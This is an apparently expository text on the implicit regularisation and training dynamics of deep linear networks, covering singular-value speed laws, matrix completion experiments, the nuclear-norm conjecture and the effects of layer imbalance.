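The balanced theory gives a relation that depends on depth. The squared size of each layer, $\lVert W\rVert^{2/N}$, changes at the rate $-2\,G\cdot W$. On hard tasks, this rate stays comparable to the loss, so the squared size grows as the integral of $t^{-p\chi}$, which is proportional to $t^{1-p\chi}$. The multiplier contains one such factor for each of the other $N-1$ layers:

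$$K=\bigl(\lVert W\rVert^{2/N}\bigr)^{N-1}\propto t^{\,(N-1)(1-p\chi)} .$$

At depth 2, this is the relation that Bordelon and Pehlevan used. At greater depths, it gives $\chi=N/[1+p(N-1)]$, which leads to Watanabe and colleagues' exponent. They make the same criticism, that the 2025 analysis applied the two-layer growth relation to all depths without deriving a multilayer version.

Bordelon and Pehlevan made their argument for networks whose layers change little during training, where $K$ is approximately 1 plus a small growing term. While that term is small, raising each layer's growth to the power $N-1$ only multiplies the term by $N-1$, so it grows with the same power of time at every depth. The power of time changes once the growth exceeds the starting value. This eventually happens on a hard task with enough features, so the depth-independent relation may describe only the early part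 of training.

Watanabe and colleagues nevertheless say the two analyses are not directly comparable, because their settings differ. Bordelon and Pehlevan take the hidden-layer width to infinity while fixing a separate parameter that controls how much the layers change. Watanabe and colleagues keep the widths proportional to the number of features and prove their result as both grow. Their proof therefore does not refute the earlier formula in Bordelon and Pehlevan's setting.

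Simulations have not settled the matter either. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that their exponent predicted the loss curves of simulated networks well on hard tasks. But the tests with different numbers of features show that a deep network's measured exponent can differ from its eventual value, so agreement at a finite size is weak evidence for either formula.

Results from nonlinear networks are mixed. Bordelon and colleagues trained depth-4 networks with ReLU and related nonlinearities to fit functions on a circle, and the two-layer exponent described the loss accurately. At $p=0.5$ that exponent is 0.67, whereas the depth-dependent formula gives 0.80 for a four-layer linear network. Their convolutional networks on CIFAR-5M followed the two-layer exponent at first but later improved faster. They suggest that nonlinear networks have additional effects after enough training, but they did not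 vary the depth to test whether it contributed.

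## Matrix completion: how large singular values outrun small ones

With several outputs, many singular values can grow at once, and the depth-induced preconditioner favours those that are already large. *Matrix completion* shows the consequences most clearly. The task is to fill in a matrix from some of its entries, as when a film service knows a few ratings from each user and wants to predict the rest. The loss counts only the observed entries $b_{ij}$:

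$$L(W)=\tfrac12\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{observed}}(W_{ij}-b_{ij})^2 .$$

Infinitely many matrices bring this loss to zero, so the task needs a further assumption, usually that the true matrix has low rank. A $100\times100$ matrix of rank 5 has only 975 degrees of freedom, so observing far fewer than all 10,000 entries can be enough to determine it.

A single matrix trained by gradient descent learns nothing about the missing entries. Their gradient is zero, so they keep their starting values. Factorisation links them to the observed ones. Suppose a $2\times2$ matrix $W$ currently has $\sigma/2$ in every position, the bottom-right entry is missing, and $G$ is $-1$ at each of the other three entries. At depth 2, the end-to-end flow gives

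$$\frac{dW}{dt}=\sigma\begin{pmatrix}2&1.5\\1.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The missing entry rises half as fast as the top-left one, although the loss does not depend on it.

### The speed law

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out how each singular value moves. Write $W=\sum_r\sigma_ru_rv_r^\top$, differentiate with respect to time, and take the component along $u_rv_r^\top$. Because $u_r$ and $v_r$ keep length one, their own changes are perpendicular to them and contribute nothing, which leaves

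$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt}=u_r^\top\frac{dW}{dt}v_r .$$

The end-to-end flow multiplies the component of $G$ along $u_rv_r^\top$ by the diagonal eigenvalue $N\sigma_r^{2-2/N}$. With $\langle G,u_rv_r^\top\rangle=u_r^\top Gv_r$ for that component, the result is

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt}=-N\,\sigma_r^{\,2-\frac2N}\,\langle G,u_rv_r^\top\rangle .$$

The law holds for balanced layers under gradient flow. It also requires singular values and vectors that vary smoothly, even when two singular values cross. Arora and colleagues proved that they can be chosen this way for any analytic loss, provided the singular values do not have to stay sorted by size.

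At depth 2, the speed is proportional to $\sigma_r$, so the logarithm of $\sigma_r$ changes at the rate $-2\langle G,u_rv_r^\top\rangle$. At depth 3 and above, the corresponding quantity is a negative power:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\sigma_r^{-(1-\frac2N)}=(N-2)\,\langle G,u_rv_r^\top\rangle .$$

For $\sigma_r$ to reach zero, the logarithm or the negative power would have to become infinite, which cannot happen in finite time if the gradient stays bounded. A positive singular value therefore stays positive. Cohen and Razin infer from this that the determinant of a square $W$ never changes sign.

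### How the singular vectors turn

The remaining components of the gradient, $g_{rr'}=u_r^\top Gv_{r'}$ with $r\ne r'$, rotate the singular vectors. For a square $W$ with distinct positive singular values, the formula of Arora and colleagues for the left vectors reads

$$u_r^\top\frac{du_{r'}}{dt}=\frac{\sigma_{r'}\,g_{rr'}+\sigma_r\,g_{r'r}}{\sigma_r^{2/N}-\sigma_{r'}^{2/N}} .$$

The formula for the right vectors is the same, but with $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{r'}$ swapped in the numerator. In the earlier example, with singular values 8 and 1 and off-diagonal gradient entries 2 and $-1$, the left vectors turn at about 0.095 radians per unit of time at depth 1 and 2 radians per unit of time at depth 3. The rate is 21 times higher at depth 3, and this factor is the mixed eigenvalue of the preconditioner.

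The singular vectors stop moving only if both numerators are zero. Since $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{r'}$ are positive and different, this requires $g_{rr'}=g_{r'r}=0$. $G$ is then diagonal in the singular vectors of $W$, so the two matrices have the same singular vectors. Earlier papers had shown the converse, that aligned vectors don't move. The condition is the same for a single matrix, where every eigenvalue is 1, so depth affects only how fast the vectors turn. In a completion run at depth 2, Arora and colleagues found that the diagonal components of $G$ were much larger than the off-diagonal ones for as long as $W$ was changing.

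### Escape times

Suppose that every entry of the target is observed and that $W$ already has the target's singular vectors. Each mode then evolves independently. If its singular value in the target is $s$, the slope along it is $\sigma-s$, and

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=N\,\sigma^{2-\frac2N}(s-\sigma).$$

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the two-layer case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), where they described long plateaus followed by rapid drops in the loss. At depth 2, $\sigma$ follows an S-shaped curve,

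$$\sigma(t)=\frac{s}{1+(s/\sigma_0-1)\,e^{-2st}},$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the starting value. It reaches half its target at about $\ln(s/\sigma_0)/(2s)$, which is $\ln(10^6s)/(2s)$ for a start at $10^{-6}$.

At greater depth, the negative power of $\sigma$ starts at $\sigma_0^{-(1-2/N)}$ and falls at the rate $(N-2)s$ while $\sigma$ is small. The mode leaves the neighbourhood of zero when this power has fallen to order 1, at the *escape time*

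$$t\approx\frac{\sigma_0^{-(1-2/N)}}{(N-2)\,s}.$$

Starting from $10^{-6}$, this time is $100/s$ at depth 3 and $500/s$ at depth 4. The times below come from the full equation for two modes with targets 2 and 1, both starting at $10^{-6}$.

| Depth | Target 2 reaches half | Target 1 reaches half | Target 1 goes from 10% to 90% in | Smaller mode when the larger is at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.20 | 0.99 |
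| 2 | 3.63 | 6.91 | 2.20 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 49.7 | 99.1 | 2.01 | 0.000008 |
| 4 | 250 | 500 | 1.80 | 0.000004 |

A single matrix learns both modes at the same time. With two or more layers, the mode with target 2 takes about half as long as the other. Adding depth barely changes this ratio, but it greatly increases the delay between the two modes and slightly shortens each rise. At depth 3, the smaller mode has hardly moved when the larger one is complete, and $W$ stays very close to a rank-one matrix for about 50 units of time. Depth also separates modes that are nearly equal. Modes with targets 1.1 and 1 reach their halfway points 0.6 units of time apart at depth 2, which is less than either takes to rise, and 9 units apart at depth 3.

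The table uses the same starting product at every depth, but in practice we usually choose the starting scale of each layer. If each layer starts with singular value $\varepsilon$, then $\sigma_0=\varepsilon^N$ and the escape time becomes $\varepsilon^{-(N-2)}/((N-2)s)$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $s=1$, the escape time is 100 at depth 3, 5,000 at depth 4 and about $1.7\times10^{11}$ at depth 8. The deep networks on the gas-sensor data stall in the same way, with the initial slope in place of $s$.

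The one-at-a-time order requires a small start. If both products start at 0.1 at depth 3, they reach half their targets at times of about 0.7 and 1.2, and their rises overlap. Wendin and Altafini describe the same contrast for linear networks in general, where training from near the origin learns the singular values in sequence, from largest to smallest, and training from farther away learns them together and faster.

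*Compressive Sensing* reports a version of the result for gradient descent with finite steps on a symmetric target, and shows that on handwritten digit data the modes separate more sharply at depths 3 and 4 than at depth 2. As a result, stopping early yields a low-rank approximation of the target, with a rank that depends on the stopping time. This can remove some of the noise when the target is a low-rank matrix plus noise. At depth 2, the effective rank of $W$ provably stays close to that of the best rank-$k$ approximation during a certain interval, but the interval can be empty when neighbouring singular values are too close.

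According to the same survey, if every layer starts as the same small multiple of the identity, which is a common choice, $W$ keeps only positive eigenvalues and never learns the target's negative ones. Making one layer slightly smaller than the others removes this obstacle, but the layers are then no longer exactly balanced.

Cao, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *A Dynamics Theory of Implicit Regularization in Deep Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, looked for the plateaus when most entries are missing. They gave a depth-6 network 30% of the entries of a $100\times100$ matrix of rank 6. The loss fell in six stages, each a plateau followed by a drop, and a new singular value rose at each stage. The modes were not fully independent, since each new one briefly disturbed those already learned. The network was trained with a version of RMSProp that divides the whole gradient by one running average,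 instead of rescaling each weight separately as usual, so it shortens the plateaus without changing the direction of a step. Their theorem covers a fully observed target and bounds the number of iterations by a multiple of the rank, which is consistent with one stage per mode but does not prove it.

### From speeds to solutions

The speed law compares how fast singular values change at a given $W$ and $G$, but does not by itself determine where training ends. When the target is fully observed, every depth reaches the same matrix if training runs long enough, and only the order of learning differs. When entries are missing, many matrices fit the data exactly, and the flow stops at the first one it reaches. The speeds can affect which matrix that is, because the large modes may fit the data before the small ones have grown.

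Arora and colleagues worked this out for a loss with a single measurement, on the assumption that the singular vectors have come to rest. A small instance has two diagonal weights and the loss

$$L=\tfrac12(2w_{11}+w_{22}-2)^2 .$$

When training starts from $W=10^{-6}I$, the matrix stays diagonal, and the slope along $w_{11}$ is always twice the slope along $w_{22}$. At depth 1, $w_{22}$ grows half as fast as $w_{11}$, and training ends at $(0.8,\,0.4)$. At depth 2, the logarithm of $w_{22}$ grows half as fast as that of $w_{11}$, and training ends at about $(0.9995,\,0.001)$. At depth 3, $w_{22}^{-1/3}$ falls half as fast as $w_{11}^{-1/3}$, and $w_{22}$ ends at about $8\times10^{-6}$. Even if $w_{11}$ grew without limit, $w_{22}$ could not get much larger than this, because both $w_{11}^{-1/3}$ and $w_{22}^{-1/3}$ start at 100, so $w_{22}^{-1/3}$ can fall by at most 50 as $w_{11}^{-1/3}$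 falls to 0.

The speeds determine the answer here because the two slopes keep a fixed ratio and a single mode can fit the measurement. In matrix completion, however, the gradient changes as each mode grows, the singular vectors rotate, and the order in which modes appear depends on which entries are missing. Any claim about the final matrix therefore needs an experiment or a further proof.

### The completion experiments

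Arora and colleagues made random $100\times100$ matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 by multiplying thin Gaussian matrices. They revealed a random set of entries, varying the number in steps of 250, and fitted networks of depth 2, 3 and 4 with hidden layers of width 100, so the architecture did not limit the rank. The layers started from independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation 0.001, and the learning rate was also 0.001. They ran plain gradient descent on all observed entries until the loss fell below $10^{-6}$ or a million iterations had passed. They measured error as the distance from the true matrix divided by that matrix's norm, over three random starts.

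Depths 3 and 4 recovered the matrix much more accurately than depth 2 when few entries were observed, and all three depths did well when many were. Depth 4 gave no visible improvement over depth 3. Results from different starting points varied too little for the differences to show in the plots.

All the layers had the same initialisation scale, so the deeper networks also started with smaller products. For random layers of this size, the largest singular value of the product is about $3\times10^{-4}$ at depth 2 and $3\times10^{-6}$ at depth 3. The smaller start probably explains only part of the gap. Under the depth-2 formula, starting 100 times smaller adds only $4.6/(2s)$ to the waiting time, whereas the wait at depth 3 grows as a power of $1/\sigma_0$. When Arora and colleagues divided the standard deviation by 2 and by 4, the depth-2 solutions moved towards lower rank and the depth-3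 solutions did not change. They thought that depth 2 might eventually match depth 3, but only with starting weights far smaller than usual.

To track the singular values directly, they ran depths 1 to 3 on a rank-5 matrix with 2,000 observed entries and on MovieLens 100K, a set of 100,000 film ratings that fills a small part of a $943\times1682$ table. They used 10,000 of these ratings to save computing time. In both cases, greater depth made singular values move more slowly while small and faster once large, and left a wider gap between a few large values and the rest. The MovieLens run matters because real ratings do not form an exactly low-rank matrix, but it tests the order and speed of learning, not whether deeper networks predict ratings better.

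Later experiments also found that a third layer helps. Zhao (2023), in *Combining Explicit and Implicit Regularization for Efficient Learning in Deep Networks*, trained factorisations of depth 2 to 5 on rank-5 matrices of the same size and found that plain gradient descent recovered the right rank only at depth 3 or more. *Compressive Sensing* reports a related test where each measurement is a random weighted sum of all the entries of a $20\times20$ matrix of rank 2, which has 76 degrees of freedom. Depths 3 and 4 recovered the matrix with close to that minimum number of measurements, while depth 2 needed clearly more.

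### The nuclear-norm conjecture

The loss does not favour low rank, so researchers asked what gradient descent implicitly minimises. One candidate was the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values. It is the standard convex substitute for rank, and choosing the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm is an established method of matrix completion. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on two factors converges to this same fit if the steps are small and the starting point is close to zero.

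They proved it for measurements whose matrices commute, meaning that the order in which two of them are multiplied does not matter. Arora and colleagues extended the proof to every depth. Commuting matrices share their eigenvectors, so in suitable coordinates $W$ stays diagonal and only its singular values move. The speed law then gives a short argument. Take depth 3 or more, let all singular values start at $\sigma_0$, and define for each mode

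$$\nu_i=1-\Bigl(\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_i}\Bigr)^{1-\frac2N},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the final value. By the speed law, the numbers $\nu_i$ are proportional to the accumulated gradient, which is a combination of the measurements. Any other exact fit $z$ gives the same measured values, so $\sum\nu_iz_i=\sum\nu_i\sigma_i$. Every $\nu_i$ is below 1, and it is close to 1 for each mode that has grown to an appreciable size. For any fit with nonnegative $z_i$, therefore,

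$$\sum_i z_i\;\ge\;\sum_i\nu_iz_i=\sum_i\nu_i\sigma_i\;\approx\;\sum_i\sigma_i .$$

No such fit has a nuclear norm appreciably below that of the trained network. At depth 2, the same argument works with logarithms.

In this diagonal setting, depth changes only how small the initialisation must be for training to end near the minimum nuclear norm. *Compressive Sensing* gives explicit bounds for networks with diagonal layers. With 100 modes, a starting product of $10^{-6}$ and a minimum nuclear norm of 1, the bounds guarantee that the trained network's nuclear norm exceeds the minimum by at most 50% at depth 2, 5.7% at depth 3 and 1.8% at depth 4.

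The commuting case is too narrow to settle the general question. At most $d$ linearly independent $d\times d$ matrices can commute with one another, while even a rank-one matrix has $2d-1$ degrees of freedom. For $d=100$, there are at most 100 measurements for 199 unknowns. The theorem therefore never applies when there are enough data to identify the matrix.

Arora and colleagues tested the conjecture by computing the fit with the smallest nuclear norm for each of their completion tasks. They also measured the effective rank of each solution, which is the exponential of the entropy $-\sum p_r\ln p_r$, where the fractions $p_r$ are the singular values divided by their sum. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, and the values 8 and 1 give about 1.42.

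When many entries were observed, the true matrix had the smallest nuclear norm, and networks of every tested depth found it. This result is consistent with a preference for either small nuclear norm or low rank. When fewer entries were observed, the two preferences led to different matrices. Networks of every tested depth then found solutions with a higher nuclear norm than necessary and a lower effective rank, and this tendency was stronger in deeper networks. Arora and colleagues noticed a similar gap in the experiments of Gunasekar and colleagues, again on tasks with too few observations for reliable recovery.

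For deeper networks, the natural candidates to replace the nuclear norm were sums of $\sigma_r^p$ with $p$ between 0 and 1, which approximate rank more closely. But Arora and colleagues constructed commuting problems in which the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which the theorem predicts at every depth, is not a local minimum of these sums. They conjectured that no single norm describes the outcome for all problems.

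### A problem in which every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved the conjecture with a matrix that has one missing entry:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}w&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every choice of $w$ fits the three observed entries. The two singular values always multiply to 1, and their sum, the nuclear norm, is $\sqrt{w^2+4}$. This is smallest at $w=0$, where both singular values are 1 and the effective rank is 2. At $w=10$ they are about 10.1 and 0.099, with an effective rank of 1.06. As $w$ grows, the effective rank falls towards 1 while every norm increases without bound, so keeping a norm low prevents the effective rank from approaching 1.

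The proof uses the determinant. Every exact fit has determinant $-1$. If training starts with a positive determinant, the determinant stays positive, and so

$$w_{11}w_{22}>w_{12}w_{21}.$$

As the loss falls, the right side approaches 1 and $w_{22}$ approaches 0, which forces $w_{11}$ to grow without limit. For example, once all three observed entries are within 0.01 of their targets, $|w_{11}|$ must exceed 98. With the usual random starts, the determinant is positive half the time, however small the weights are. Gradient descent on a single matrix would leave $w_{11}$ at its starting value.

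The argument assumes that training brings the loss to zero. Razin and Cohen proved this for depth 2 when $W$ starts as a multiple of the identity no larger than $I$, and relied on experiments for other cases. In those experiments, the missing entry grew as the loss fell. Greater depth and smaller starting weights made the growth last longer, with the largest change between depth 2 and depth 3.

The original conjecture applies only if training converges to a finite matrix, which it doesn't here. If the observed 0 is replaced by 0.01, training can converge to a finite matrix. The nuclear norm is then smallest near $w=0.01$, where it is about 2. But if training starts with a positive determinant, any exact fit it can approach has $w\ge100$, and at $w=100$ the matrix has rank exactly one. The effect therefore doesn't require a zero entry, although it weakens as that entry moves further from zero.

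This example rules out norms as a general explanation, but it is weaker evidence that depth minimises rank. It depends on the barrier that stops singular values from reaching zero, which already exists at depth 2, not on large modes growing faster than small ones. The proof also does not show that $w$ grows from the other half of the random starts, where the determinant is negative.

### Greedy low-rank learning

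Cohen and Razin propose describing how training proceeds instead of looking for a quantity it minimises. When the weights start small, one mode after another reaches the size at which it grows quickly, so training in effect searches rank-one matrices first, then rank-two matrices, and so on until it fits the data. Li, Luo and Lyu developed this idea in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020). Their procedure, *greedy low-rank learning*, starts at the zero matrix and adds the rank-one direction along which the loss falls fastest. It then optimises at that rank and adds another direction only if the loss can still fall. They argue that at depth 2, under certain conditions, gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialisation follows this procedure.

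The greedy account explains both sets of experiments. Training stops adding modes once the observed entries fit, and it keeps a large singular value even when a different fit would have a smaller nuclear norm. Training may not reach the lowest possible rank, because a direction that is best at first may not belong to the best final solution. Finding the lowest-rank fit is computationally hard in the worst case, so Razin and Cohen refer to a local search for low rank.

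Guarantees that gradient descent recovers the true matrix exist mainly for two layers. *Compressive Sensing*, a survey from August 2026, describes proofs for gradient descent from small random starts. These proofs require the measurements to approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. When each measurement is a random weighted sum of all the entries, the number of measurements in the proofs grows as $\kappa^6r^2d$, where $r$ is the rank and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value. The degrees of freedom grow only as $rd$, and nobody knows whether the extra factors are necessary. The proofs don't cover matrix completion, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved has rank one but its measurements are all zero. The survey lists extending the proofs to depth 3 and above, where the experiments show the clearest advantage, as an open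 problem.

### Penalties that imitate depth

Another question is whether an explicit penalty can give a single matrix the same preference for low rank. Zhao added to the loss a multiple of the ratio

$$R(W)=\frac{\lVert W\rVert_*}{\lVert W\rVert_F}=\frac{\sum_r\sigma_r}{\sqrt{\sum_r\sigma_r^2}} .$$

This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and $\sqrt k$ for a matrix with $k$ equal singular values. Scaling $W$ does not change it. Gradient descent on $R$ raises every singular value above $\lVert W\rVert_F^2/\lVert W\rVert_*$ and lowers every one below it. For singular values 8 and 1, the threshold is about 7.2, so the penalty raises the 8 and lowers the 1. A nuclear norm penalty would lower both equally.

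Zhao tested the penalty on rank-5 matrices of size $100\times100$ with several optimisers. In these selected results, "rank" means the effective rank of the solution.

| Optimiser and penalty | Depth 1: error | Depth 1: rank | Depth 3: error | Depth 3: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, none | 0.83 | 72 | 0.00001 | 5 |
| Gradient descent, ratio | 0.81 | 67 | 0.51 | 3 |
| Adam, none | 1.00 | 79 | 0.04 | 6 |
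| Adam, nuclear norm | 0.36 | 6 | 0.30 | 5 |
| Adam, ratio | 0.0000004 | 5 | 0.0000004 | 5 |

With Adam and the ratio penalty, a single matrix recovered the target as well as a depth-3 network did. With plain gradient descent, the penalty barely helped a single matrix and made the depth-3 network much worse. Adamax, a variant of Adam, matched Adam's result with a single matrix. RMSProp came close, with an error of 0.0002, but AdaGrad failed, with an error of 0.58.

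The missing entries may explain why Adam and gradient descent differ. On a single matrix, these entries get no gradient from the data and only a tiny one from the penalty. Gradient descent moves them in proportion to that gradient. Adam divides by each entry's recent gradient size, so even a weak penalty can produce steps of normal size. This would also explain why Zhao's results at depth 1 held for penalty strengths from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-1}$.

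The theorem that no penalty reproduces the effect of depth concerns the path of plain gradient descent with one output, so the result does not contradict it. Zhao, who used a different optimiser, reproduced the outcome of training but doubts that the mechanism is the same. Adam by itself changes the order of learning. In Zhao's deep networks, the singular values rose at more similar times under Adam than under gradient descent. Muon, an optimiser that equalises the singular values of each update, alters the order further.

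The penalty also worked on real ratings. On MovieLens 100K, with 90% of the ratings used for training, a single matrix trained by Adam had a typical prediction error of 1.844 on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding the penalty reduced the error to 0.915, close to the 0.883 of the best specialised system in Zhao's comparison, which also used information about users and films. With gradient descent instead of Adam, the error stayed at 2.808 even with the penalty. The comparison included no deep linear network, so it doesn't show how the penalty compares with depth for predicting ratings.

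## Layers that start out of balance

Most results for single outputs and for matrix completion assume balanced layers. Gradient flow without weight decay conserves the imbalance between layers, so layers that start far out of balance stay that way. Their product then follows a different transformation of the gradient than it would with balanced layers, and large singular values can lose their tendency to change faster than small ones.

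### The formula without balance

Let $A_j$ and $B_j$ again be the products of the layers above and below $W_j$. For any starting weights, $W$ obeys

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{vec}(W)}{dt}=-P\,\mathrm{vec}(G),\qquad P=\sum_{j=1}^N B_j^\top B_j\otimes A_jA_j^\top .$$

The matrices $B_j^\top B_j$ and $A_jA_j^\top$ are positive semidefinite (symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues). The preconditioner $P$ is therefore positive semidefinite too, so the loss still cannot rise under the flow. But as Menon and Yu point out, the flow does not give a closed equation for $W$, because the partial products depend on how $W$ is factored into layers.

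Suppose $W$ is again the diagonal matrix with entries 8 and 1, at depth 2. Balanced layers give the large mode a multiplier of 16 and the small one a multiplier of 2. Now let $W_2$ have diagonal entries $\sqrt8$ and $10$, and let $W_1$ have $\sqrt8$ and $0.1$. The product is still $W$, but the small mode's multiplier is now $100+0.01$, about six times that of the large mode.

The singular vectors of $W$ can also stop being the natural directions. The layers

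$$W_2=\begin{pmatrix}8&-8\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

have the same product once more. If the only nonzero entry of the gradient is a 1 in the top-left corner, the transformed gradient is

$$W_2W_2^\top G+G\,W_1^\top W_1=\begin{pmatrix}129&1\\-8&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A slope along the large mode alone now rotates the singular vectors as well.

### Two numbers of unequal size

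For a product $w=ab$ with imbalance $c=a^2-b^2$, the multiplier $a^2+b^2=\sqrt{c^2+4w^2}$ stays close to $|c|$ while $|w|$ is well below $|c|/2$. The table compares the multipliers of a small and a large product. It also gives the time that two separate products, both starting at $10^{-6}$ and with targets 2 and 1, take to reach half their targets under squared loss.

| Imbalance $c$ | Multiplier at $w=0.1$ | Multiplier at $w=10$ | Target 2 reaches half | Target 1 reaches half |
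|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 20.0 | 3.63 | 6.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 20.0 | 1.67 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 20.0 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 22.4 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

At $c=10$ the bias towards large values has almost gone, and both products approach their targets together, as two plain weights would. An imbalance of 0.01 does not change the order of learning but more than halves the waiting times. It hardly affects the multiplier at $w=0.1$, but at the starting value of $10^{-6}$ it raises the multiplier from 0.000002 to 0.01. When $c$ is small compared with the target $s$ but large compared with the starting product, the time to reach half the target is about $\ln(4s/|c|)/(2s)$, the same as for a balanced product that starts at $|c|/4$.

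Imbalance therefore speeds up gradient flow. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) reports that more imbalance gave faster convergence in experiments with two-layer linear networks and a small, fixed step size. The paper warns that this may not hold for step sizes near the stability limit, since imbalance could lower that limit. Imbalance does lower the limit for scalars. At a target of 2, raising $c$ from 0 to 10 raises the curvature from 4 to about 10.8, so the largest stable learning rate falls from 0.5 to about 0.19. But the waiting time for the target of 1 falls a hundredfold, because the balanced product spends most of its time near zero, so imbalance still gives faster convergence here despite the lower limit.

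Imbalance also lets a product cross zero, which a balanced product cannot do. If the target changes from 1 to $-1$, a product with $c=1$ still has a multiplier of 1 at zero, so it passes through zero.

With three or more layers, one large layer can act as a nearly constant factor. If the layers are the numbers $K$, $x$ and $x$, with $K$ much larger than $x$, their product is $w=Kx^2$ and its multiplier is $2Kw+(w/K)^2$. The last term is negligible, so the multiplier grows in proportion to $w$, as at depth 2. With three balanced layers, it would grow as $w^{4/3}$. If two of the three layers are large, the multiplier is nearly constant and the network trains almost like a single weight.

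### The sign of the imbalance

For two scalars, the multiplier depends on the size of $c$ but not its sign. With several inputs and one output, the sign matters too. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves this case exactly, using a row of weights $W_1$ as the first layer and a single number $W_2$ as the second. The imbalance is $c=W_2^2-\lVert W_1\rVert^2$. With $\kappa=\sqrt{c^2+4\lVert W\rVert^2}$, the preconditioner multiplies the gradient component along $W$ by $\kappa$ and every component perpendicular to $W$ by $(\kappa+c)/2$, which equals $W_2^2$.

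For a $W$ of length 1, the two multipliers are:

| Imbalance $c$ | Along $W$ | Perpendicular to $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −10 | 10.2 | 0.099 |

A large positive imbalance removes the preference for the current direction, while a large negative imbalance increases that preference from a factor of 2 to about 100. The gradient of each layer contains the other layer as a factor, so the smaller layer moves faster. $W$ can turn towards any target if the smaller layer is $W_1$, but can quickly change only its length if the smaller layer is $W_2$, which is a single number. Kunin and colleagues call a start with positive imbalance *upstream*, because the earlier layer learns faster, and a start with negative imbalance *downstream*.

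When the data leave some weights undetermined, the sign of the imbalance $c$ also affects the final solution. In the earlier example, with a single training input $(1,0)$, a label of 1 and a start at $W=(0.01,\,0.01)$, balanced layers end at about $(1,\,0.084)$. With $c=10$ the flow ends at $(1,\,0.010)$, as it would for a plain weight vector. With $c=-1$ it ends at $(1,\,0.62)$, and with $c=-10$ at $(1,\,0.98)$, almost exactly in its starting direction. Kunin and colleagues proved that, in general, the solution is a compromise between small length and the starting direction, and that the starting direction dominates when the imbalance is strongly negative. Their proof extends the mirror-flow result of Azulay and colleagues to negative imbalance.

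If the data determine every weight, all three starts reach the same solution. From the downstream start, training first fits the data as well as it can by changing only the length of $W$, and then turns $W$ at a rate proportional to $1/|c|$.

### Lazy and rich training

These differences are part of a wider distinction between *lazy* and *rich* training. In the lazy regime, the map from the gradient to the movement of the network's outputs barely changes during training. In the rich regime, the map changes with the weights, so what the network has already learned affects what it learns next. For a linear network, this map is the preconditioner combined with the training inputs. Lazy training can still move $W$ a long way while the preconditioner stays nearly fixed.

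To measure the change, Kunin and colleagues use the *neural tangent kernel*, a matrix with one entry for each pair of training examples. Each entry describes how a gradient step on one example changes the network's output for the other. Their *kernel distance* is one minus the cosine similarity between the kernel at the start of training and the kernel later on, so it stays near zero in lazy training.

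Large weights in all layers produce lazy training, because the weights then change little relative to their size. Imbalance between layers can also produce lazy training, even when the product starts near zero. With one output, a large positive imbalance keeps the preconditioner at approximately $c$ times the identity throughout training. If the imbalance is large and negative, the preconditioner stays nearly constant only until $W$ starts to change direction, which Kunin and colleagues call a delayed rich regime. In linear networks, they found rapid rich learning only when the layers started in balance.

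### Matrices with a uniform imbalance

For two full matrices, the singular value decomposition of $W$ becomes useful again if the imbalance is a multiple of the identity, $W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top=cI$. Suppose both layers are square. Then

$$W^\top W=W_1^\top(W_1W_1^\top+cI)W_1=(W_1^\top W_1)^2+c\,W_1^\top W_1 .$$

Completing the square gives $W_1^\top W_1=\sqrt{W^\top W+\tfrac{c^2}4I}-\tfrac c2I$. The same steps give $W_2W_2^\top=\sqrt{WW^\top+\tfrac{c^2}4I}+\tfrac c2I$. In the end-to-end flow the two terms $\pm\tfrac c2$ cancel, which leaves the equation of Kunin and colleagues:

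$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-G\sqrt{W^\top W+\tfrac{c^2}4I}-\sqrt{WW^\top+\tfrac{c^2}4I}\;G .$$

The eigendirections are $u_rv_{r'}^\top$, as for balanced layers, and the eigenvalues are

$$p_{rr'}=\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\tfrac{c^2}4}+\sqrt{\sigma_{r'}^2+\tfrac{c^2}4}.$$

For $r=r'$ this is $\sqrt{c^2+4\sigma_r^2}$, so each singular value follows the scalar formula. The eigenvalues for singular values 8 and 1 are:

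| Imbalance $c$ | $u_1v_1^\top$ | $u_1v_2^\top$ and $u_2v_1^\top$ | $u_2v_2^\top$ | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 16.1 | 9.5 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 25.6 | 22.9 | 20.1 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 200.6 | 200.3 | 200.0 | 1.003 |

When $c\neq0$, no direction is frozen, because the eigenvalue for a pair of zero singular values is $|c|>0$. The rank of $W$ can therefore rise from any starting point.

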